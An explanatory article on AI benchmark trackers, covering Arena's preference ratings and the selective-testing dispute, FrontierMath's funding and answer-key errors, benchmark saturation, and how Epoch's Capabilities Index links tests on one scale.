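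Many requests to a chatbot, such as a request for a poem, have no correct answer to check against, so Arena (formerly LMArena, and before that Chatbot Arena) relies on people's preferences. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. A user types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models chosen at random and picks the better one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls it one of the most influential leaderboards in the field and says billions of dollars of investment depend on its scores.

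Arena can't simply rank models by how often they win, because some meet stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a rating *R*. On the usual scale, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a 100-point lead raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models that have never been paired can still be compared through the opponents they share. This requires the votes to be a fair sample and preferences to be consistent, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C.

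*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the votes are not a fair sample. Using data on about two million votes and 243 models, it found that some companies test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The paper found no academic laboratory doing the same.

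Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical. After 3,000 votes, the chance variation in a rating has a standard deviation of about six points. If a company entered ten copies of one model, the highest rating would average about ten points above the model's true rating. With 50 copies, it would average about 14 points above.

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them.

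The gap between the identical copies is ordinary statistical noise, as Arena's *Our Response* argues, because their margins of error overlap. But a company can exploit that noise by publishing only its best score. A 17-point lead also means winning only about 52% of votes, so small differences in rank deserve little attention whether or not anyone has selected the scores.

The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently: a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena says the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. As an estimate of the effect of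 luck alone, Arena's figure is much more plausible, and it is close to the rough calculation above.

Bigger gains require versions that are truly different. Arena sees no harm in testing such versions, arguing that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That defence works if the company then releases the same version to the public, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that it will. The defence also depends on the version Arena's users like best being the best for other purposes.

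Another dispute is about who receives users' prompts, which are useful for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Arena complained that they put the share of open models at only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The low figure, 8.9% in the paper, covers only fully open-source models, and the paper lists models with only their weights public separately, at 29.7%. The two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. OpenAI and Google therefore received about as much data as all 124 open models in the study. Arena says it shows the strongest models more often to give users a better experience.

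To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. This shows that a company can tune a model to the kind of question Arena's users ask. But as Arena points out, ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a rating from human voters would rise.

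Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Cohere, which enters its models on Arena. They want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit companies to about three private versions at a time. Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and were open to everyone. It planned to keep private testing, but if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. If the final rating combines those votes with 2,000 earlier ones, about half of any excess due to luck will remain when Arena removes the provisional label.

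### Summarising the field

The AI Index relies on other people's measurements. It grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence and has tracked the field since 2017. A steering committee of academics and industry experts leads it, and a small staff works with outside contributors on each chapter. For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI lists data from Epoch AI, the code-sharing site GitHub, LinkedIn, the consultancy McKinsey and three other organisations. Its contents are an editorial decision, so the Index can cover subjects that have no leaderboard, such as public opinion or the number of reported AI incidents (362 in the latest count, up from 233 in 2024).

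That breadth allows useful comparisons. In 2026 the Index reported that robots succeeded at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a computer simulation, but at only 12% of household tasks. Anyone who looked only at the simulation would badly misjudge how soon robots might do housework. The Index also found that, as of March 2026, the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival.

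Another of its main findings is that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. This finding is less secure, because OpenAI had dropped the benchmark over contamination two months before the report came out in April 2026. Some of the improvement is surely real, but the figure can't show how much. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the chapter on test results, does warn of growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks.

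A summary can repeat the faults of its sources, and it can also make one source look like two. Epoch supplies data to Stanford's Index, so a figure that appears in both may come from a single measurement. Stanford names its suppliers and publishes the data behind its charts so that readers can trace a number to its origin.

The Index calls itself independent, although its steering committee includes people from Google and Anthropic. One of them is Jack Clark of Anthropic, who helped compile one of the collections that the EFF merged into its notebook.

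### Who pays, and what survives a closure

Epoch depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The same grant-maker, under an earlier name, gave the EFF $199,000. Epoch's grants fund much more than the hub, but they also pay for staff to maintain it, which the EFF never had.

Epoch also does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it tests, and it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It discloses this and says it asks for full editorial control over anything it publishes. Disclosure helps outsiders watch for bias, but Epoch still has an incentive to keep its clients happy, which is one more reason to value the public records of each run.

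Papers with Code shut down despite having a rich owner and volunteers. The revival depends largely on one engineer using AI agents, so it needs far less labour but could stop just as suddenly. Arena has turned from a university project into a company. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, describes the votes, which users provide for free, as the basis of Arena's product.

When Meta closed Papers with Code, the data survived because copies already existed. The site had offered its full dataset for download, including the tables of results, in the format used by the program that could also import the EFF's scores. CodeSOTA reports that an archive remains on GitHub, but that the service that let other software look up results is gone. Researchers had also built several datasets from the site, as Timmer and colleagues describe. None of these copies receives new results or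 corrections, so they are useful for studying past results but not for finding the current record.

A project's licence affects what a successor could do with its work. Papers with Code and Epoch both let others adapt their data if they give credit, and Papers with Code also required them to share the result on the same terms. Stanford lets people pass on the AI Index report, but they need permission to distribute an altered version. If Arena closed, outsiders could recalculate many of its old ratings from the roughly two million votes it has released, but about 1.9 million of those votes come without the users' prompts.

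## How do trackers choose what to measure, and when does a test stop being useful?

A tracker's maintainers want tests that are hard but not impossible for current AI systems, that a computer can score, and that enough systems have taken to show a trend. They also want tests that resemble real work, come with a human baseline, contain nothing from the models' training data, and cost little to run. Few tests meet all these conditions, and those that do tend to stop meeting them before long.

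### What maintainers look for

Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The last two aims conflict, because a test takes time to become widely used and models improve in the meantime.

Difficulty matters because a test is most informative in the middle of its range. Near 0% and near 100%, models of quite different ability get similar scores. On some tests the middle covers only a narrow span of ability, so a small gain in general ability raises the score a lot. Epoch expects those tests to saturate quickly.

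Measuring a trend also requires comparable scores for many models. Epoch AI's index excludes models with fewer than four benchmark scores. It also excludes tests that rate models by votes, such as Arena, because its method needs scores between 0% and 100%.

Human baselines are expensive. METR grades tasks by how long they take people. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can spare the month it would take. Testing the models can cost even more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 unsolved mathematics problems with a budget of $300 per problem. One run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $20,000.

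Keeping questions private guards against contamination, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them. FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, turned out to contain a large number of mistakes.

### What a computer can mark

A tracker that covers hundreds of models cannot hire experts to read every answer, so it needs tests that can be marked automatically. This requirement probably excludes more tasks than any other. Lee points out that most benchmarks consist of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Tasks at work often depend on other people, their goals may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good, though Epoch's index does include tests built from paid work.

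GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then acknowledged that closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Even within mathematics, the method of marking changes what a test measures. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model can earn the point even if it can't prove that answer. According to QbitAI (量子位), Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The marking program would give both methods the same credit if both reached the right answer.

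First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems, relies on experts who read whole proofs. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review. OpenAI separately tried the problems with a newer model and announced that six of its proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. Expert marking is slow and can leave the score in doubt. For example, Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got "six or seven" right on the second set of ten problems.

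FrontierMath Erdős combines real proofs with automatic marking. The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a program then checks every step. The drawback is that a model could solve a problem and still fail the test because it couldn't write the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a famous geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, its proof took 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the original proof could cite.

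### How quickly tests wear out

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues published the first large survey of saturation, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They used data from Papers with Code to map 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large share had quickly approached saturation, and many others had never come into wide use. Progress often came in unforeseen bursts. Anyone choosing tests for a tracker at that time had to avoid both nearly saturated tests and rarely used ones.

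MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, is a typical example of a test that became less useful as scores rose. Lee traces the scores from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models all scored between 88% and 93%, so the differences between them could be noise, and companies stopped reporting their results. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, one of MMLU's successors, rose from 13.4% at the exam's release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

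For a more systematic count, Akhtar and colleagues calculated a saturation index for the 60 language-model benchmarks in their 2026 study. They took the best score on each test, *s₁*, and the fifth best, *s₅*, and compared the gap with the uncertainty expected on a test of *n* questions:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

S = exp(−R²)

An *S* near 1 means the five leading models are too close to tell apart. In the study, 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

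The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how the formula treats test size. Suppose the top five models score between 90% and 92% on a test of 10,000 questions. The formula divides the variance by the square root of *n*, the number of questions, and gives an *S* of 0.78, which is high. The usual standard error divides the variance by *n*, which would make *S* practically zero and mean that the models clearly differ. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. When they tried the usual version, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.

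The index also ignores how close the scores are to the maximum. A test on which five models all score about 30% would count as highly saturated, although this fits the paper's own definition of *stagnation*, because a better model could still score higher.

Saturation was only slightly more common among older tests. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had already lost most of their power to separate the leading models, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also found less saturation in tests with more questions, but this is partly a result of its formula, which gives any given score gap more weight as the number of questions grows.

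A test can also be saturated under one set of conditions but not another. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special scaffold for OpenAI's models. Live Science reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024, when leading models were getting similar scores on older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians helped create its 300 original problems, which are divided into three tiers. According to QbitAI, Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles exploratory research early in a doctorate. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest, thought AI might not be able to solve them for several years.

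A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reports that an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. The quotation in Meyer's title is from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who was attacking how OpenAI had presented o3.

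*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's deal with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems, and can see all the questions and all but 50 of the answers. Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but it needs written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

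The critics were right about disclosure. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, conceded the point in a reply to the LessWrong complaint *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and wrote that the mathematicians "deserved to know who might have access to their work".

Nobody has settled whether OpenAI's access to the problems raised o3's score. Besiroglu cited a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them, which is weak protection. He also pointed to a held-out set that would allow an independent check, but Epoch clarified that the set was still unfinished.

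OpenAI's figures were also hard to reproduce. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI's results may differ because it used a stronger scaffold, more computing time or a different selection of problems. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch 290.

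Later models' scores show little sign of leaked answers. On Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose answers OpenAI held and 42% of the rest. A leak would produce a gap in this direction, but so could chance, and on Tier 4 the gap went the other way. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which had no access to the private problems. Its Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 by June 2026, according to The Decoder, so OpenAI's access can't explain the whole rise in scores, even if it may have helped o3.

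### Errors in the answer key

Early human reviews had found mistakes in about one in 20 FrontierMath problems, according to a company blog, Digital Applied (2026). After OpenAI found more errors than expected, Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the corrected version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set.

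Errors of this kind lower strong models' scores most, because strong models lose points for correct answers on problems that weak models would have failed anyway. On one public problem with faulty wording, several models gave the right answer to the question as written, but it did not match the official answer.

In an earlier correction, in January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 and adjusted the scores. After the fix, GPT-5.2 Pro had both problems right, GPT-5 Pro had one, and most other models had neither. Each problem is worth about two percentage points, so the errors had understated GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over most other models by up to four points.

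Errors in the problems lowered the highest possible score on Tiers 1–3, as they did on Tier 4. According to Epoch AI, 43% of the original problems in Tiers 1–3 had errors, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was nearly 90% of what a model could get. In October 2025, before anyone knew this, Epoch published a newsletter titled *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* still lists. At least part of that limit came from errors in the test. If Epoch had never checked the problems, the best scores would have levelled off below 60%, and it would have been natural to conclude that AI had stopped improving at mathematics.

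### Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent a few weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. At launch, the models had together solved three, using correct assumptions that they had not properly justified.

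| Date | Model | Best score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The corrections account for part of the jump from 38% to 88%, but the testing conditions had also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out, and retested some recent models. Technical faults also affected some scores. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's 19% counts three problems as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing.

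The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the other 41. The Decoder reported 88% for Claude Fable 5 and QbitAI reported 90.2%, which correspond to 36 and 37 problems, a difference of one problem. Astra therefore leads Fable 5 by three or four problems, which could be luck, so the tier can no longer rank the two.

According to QbitAI, when Epoch declared the tier saturated, AI models had together solved every problem at least once across all their attempts, but no single run had solved them all.

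The result is real progress. Saturating a test is good news when the test is sound, and Pantone's account suggests that Astra can do the mathematics as well as find the final number. But Tier 4 contains problems whose authors already knew the answer. On FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems nobody had solved, Astra solved two of 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

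Those zeros also show the drawback of a very hard test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are 13 points apart on Tier 4 but tie on the new benchmark. Results also depend on the budget. In further attempts, many with more money per problem, Epoch AI found that Astra could solve five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch excluded these results from the official score because the conditions varied.

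### Questions a model has already seen

Contamination may have inflated GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI reported a score of 100% on the original test. On a version rebuilt without historical software flaws, the model scored 39%, according to Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*. The 61-point gap is best treated as an upper limit on the distortion, since the new flaws may be harder to exploit. Even so, a chart that showed only the 100% would badly overstate how well the model handles flaws it has never seen.

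One defence is to keep the questions private. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they advise test makers not to rely on secrecy. Their sample included only four private tests, too few to settle the matter. Saturation is also the wrong way to judge privacy. Hiding the questions makes it less likely that a high score comes from having seen them before, but it cannot stop models from improving. Tier 4, for example, lasted 14 months although it was almost entirely private.

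Test makers can also write new questions, as First Proof's organisers did for their second round, but the new set may be easier or harder than the last. AI systems produced two accepted proofs in the organisers' first trial and six or seven in the second round. Both the problems and the models had changed, so the difference is not a reliable measure of progress.

FrontierMath Erdős uses public questions that were unsolved in August 2026. A model whose training data ends before then cannot have memorised a solution. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest. This should work for a while, but that set will shrink, and it will probably get harder as the easier problems are solved first.

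### What never enters the record

The choice of tests biases the record towards visible progress. If every model fails a test, a tracker has no progress to plot. For its indices of ability in particular fields, Epoch AI requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks. This rule is statistically sensible, but it limits the data to tasks on which models already partly succeed. Companies also stop reporting tests that their models have mastered. Most published curves therefore show the period when scores rise fastest, and a reader who sees dozens of them may conclude that AI is improving equally fast at everything.

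Studies of benchmarks also have this bias. Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks from developers' reports, kept only those that appeared in at least five reports, and then added others from research papers. A test that companies left out of their reports, perhaps because their models did badly on it, was less likely to be included.

Successes also get more publicity than failures. By the summer of 2026, AI had solved several open mathematics problems, but outsiders did not know how many attempts had failed. Adamczewski and Bloom argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study, so they gave five models the same problems and the same budget. Each model attempted each of the 68 problems once, and the 340 attempts produced two solutions.

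An ability that has no test doesn't show up in a tracker unless the tracker lists it anyway, as the EFF's notebook did. Lee expects the gap between what people can measure and what they care about to widen as models take on work that lasts weeks or months. Without tests, people could miss a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses. For example, a model might become much better or much worse at settling a disagreement between colleagues with no change in its FrontierMath score.

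## Can results from different tests be put on one scale?

A record of AI progress over many years needs a common scale because, according to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Each test also covers only part of the range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is far more capable. OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, so neither test can rank all four models.

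A tracker can average the scores from a current set of tests and replace tests that no longer distinguish between AI systems. Or it can use a statistical model to estimate how hard each test is and adjust the scores for difficulty.

### Averaging a current set of tests

Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index by averaging test scores. Version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

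| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
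| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

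*AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) gives Mistral Large 4 category scores of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general ability. Their average is 26.05, and the model's official total is 26.0.

Artificial Analysis has to convert one component, AA-Briefcase, before combining it with the others, because it produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons, like a chess rating, rather than a percentage. The company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 therefore becomes 0.25, and a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same gain would have added 1.5 points, so choices like this affect the total as much as the published weights do.

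This kind of average suits someone choosing a model today, because all the models take the same tests under the same conditions. It works less well as a long record, because the tests keep changing, and a chart that joined the scores would mix changes in the models with changes in the tests. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis removed several familiar tests and made the index harder, so that top models scored 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. By June the company had moved to version 4.1, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September it dropped GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0 was in use by the start of November.

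Old models also drop out when the tests change, unless somebody pays to retest them. Raschka's gallery of language models includes 87 that have a page on the company's site, but only 15 of them had a version 5.0 score on 2 November. Raschka therefore stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately and does not convert between them.

### Linking tests through the models they share

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. *Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, deals with it by estimating test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adapts this method to AI. It uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, because many benchmarks don't publish those answers.

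The method needs a rule that connects ability to scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* starts with a simple one, in which a model's score rises in a straight line as its capability rises, except that it can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Real scores probably level off gradually near those limits, so the paper replaces the line with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

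*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Solving the equation for the difference between them gives

α(C − D) = ln(s / (1 − s))

where *s* is the score as a fraction. The right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. If the slope is 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7:

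| Capability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The formula has the same shape as the one behind Arena's ratings, with the test in place of the opposing model.

Suppose that three models have taken two tests, P and Q, and that both tests have a slope of 1. The scores are invented.

| Model | Test P | Test Q |
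|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | Not taken |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | Not taken | 50% |

B did much worse on Q than on P, which suggests that Q is harder. Averaging the available scores ignores that difference and would put A first with 73%, B second with 57.5% and C last with 50%. The formula shows how much harder Q is than P.

If P's difficulty is set at 0, A's score of 73% puts its capability one unit higher, at 1, and B's 88% puts B at 2. B scored 27% on Q, so Q must be one unit above B, at 3. C scored 50% on Q, so C's capability equals Q's difficulty, which is 3. C is therefore about two units more capable than A, although they never took the same test. Ranking by the averages gives the reverse order.

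This result can be checked. If it is right, C should score about 95% on P and A should score about 12% on Q.

In this example, the comparison between C and A depends entirely on B, so an error in B's score can distort it. Suppose that some of Q's questions had leaked into B's training data and raised its score on Q from 27% to 50%. The method would then put Q's difficulty at 2, equal to B's capability. C's estimated capability would also fall to 2, halving its lead over A, though C itself had not changed. Epoch reduces this risk by using many models to connect each pair of tests, so that one bad score has less influence.

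### Why GPT-5 scores 150

Test scores depend only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so they can't determine where the scale starts. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every expected score the same. The scores can't determine the size of a unit either, because multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten also leaves the expected scores the same.

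Someone has to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A and C in the example were those two models, the two units between them would become 20 points, B would be at 140, and each test's slope would be 0.1, but the expected scores would stay the same.

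So ratios between scores are meaningless. GPT-5's ECI is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but on the paper's scale its score is 46% higher (2.65 against 1.81). Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is. Celsius temperatures have the same problem, since 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

ECI values are easier to interpret alongside scores on familiar tests. In data that Epoch AI published from an earlier version of the index, the original GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126. It scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of a hard mathematics contest. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath.

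### What the slope does

Two tests can be equally hard on average, but their scores can still change very differently as AI improves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of machine learning on unusual data, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both of which have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
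| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A model that improves from 140 to 150 should gain 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 20 on WeirdML. The same improvement would look like a breakthrough to someone who followed only ARC-AGI and like steady progress to someone who followed only WeirdML. A simple average of the two scores would also give ARC-AGI more than twice as much influence over this range.

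ARC-AGI has a steeper slope than WeirdML, so it separates models of similar ability more sharply near its own difficulty, but WeirdML stays informative over a wider range. In the formula, the distance on the scale between scores of 20% and 80% is about 2.8 divided by the slope, so a test with half the slope covers twice the range. The slope probably reflects the mix of questions, since scores should rise gradually on a test with both easy and very hard ones.

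### How Epoch calculates the index now

Epoch first adjusts the scores. On a test with four options per question, random guessing should score 25%, so Epoch counts 25% as zero. A raw score of 62.5% then becomes 50%. Epoch also corrects for known errors in the answer key, so that the highest attainable score becomes 100%. When a model has scores on both the original and corrected versions of a FrontierMath test, Epoch uses only the corrected one.

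If a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest. This is reasonable for an index of what models can do at their best, but it favours models tested under more settings, because the best of several scores is partly luck.

Until November 2026, Epoch looked for the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores, by minimising the sum of the squared errors plus a small penalty for extreme values. On 4 November it switched to a Bayesian model, which finds a range of plausible values for each number. According to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's profile page for the head of the team, it switched to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

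The Bayesian calculation starts by treating all capabilities and difficulties within wide ranges as equally likely, then uses the scores to narrow these to plausible combinations. It doesn't use a model's release date, developer or computing power, so a newer model doesn't get a higher ECI just for being newer. The published ECI is the average of the plausible values, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

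The calculation also allows for some tests being noisier than others. It estimates each benchmark's typical error at an expected score of 50% and reduces it towards 0% and 100%. A test with a typical error of five percentage points at an expected score of 50% would have a typical error of three points at 90%.

To enter the index, a model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after these adjustments. Epoch previously required only four scores of any size, but scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's capability. Once a model qualifies, Epoch keeps its very high and very low scores too.

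This rule makes the index depend on a steady supply of hard tests. If a new model scored above 90% on everything, Epoch would have to leave it out until someone wrote harder questions, even though it might be the best model in the world. A test's difficulty is also hard to estimate when nearly every model fails it, as can happen with new tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high.

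Epoch fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two models have no intervals, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. The intervals also assume that the formula is right. They cover uncertainty from few or noisy scores, but not the possibility that a model's ability takes more than one number to describe or that the S-shaped curve is the wrong one.

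Epoch calculates all ECI scores together, so a model's score can change when Epoch adds results for other models. Anyone who quotes a score should give the date.

### How well one number predicts the scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains the main test of the method. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The formula reproduced the known scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation (an R² of 0.81) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

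The paper then compared its capability estimates with METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and the rest to check it. The R² was 0.85. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but that figure means little because it comes from only about ten models.

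This is good evidence that the index captures more than a typical single test. It is weaker evidence that the index measures general ability, because newer models tend to do better on almost everything, and two measures that both rise over time will correlate even if they have little else in common. The comparison also isn't an independent check on today's ECI, because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks it uses.

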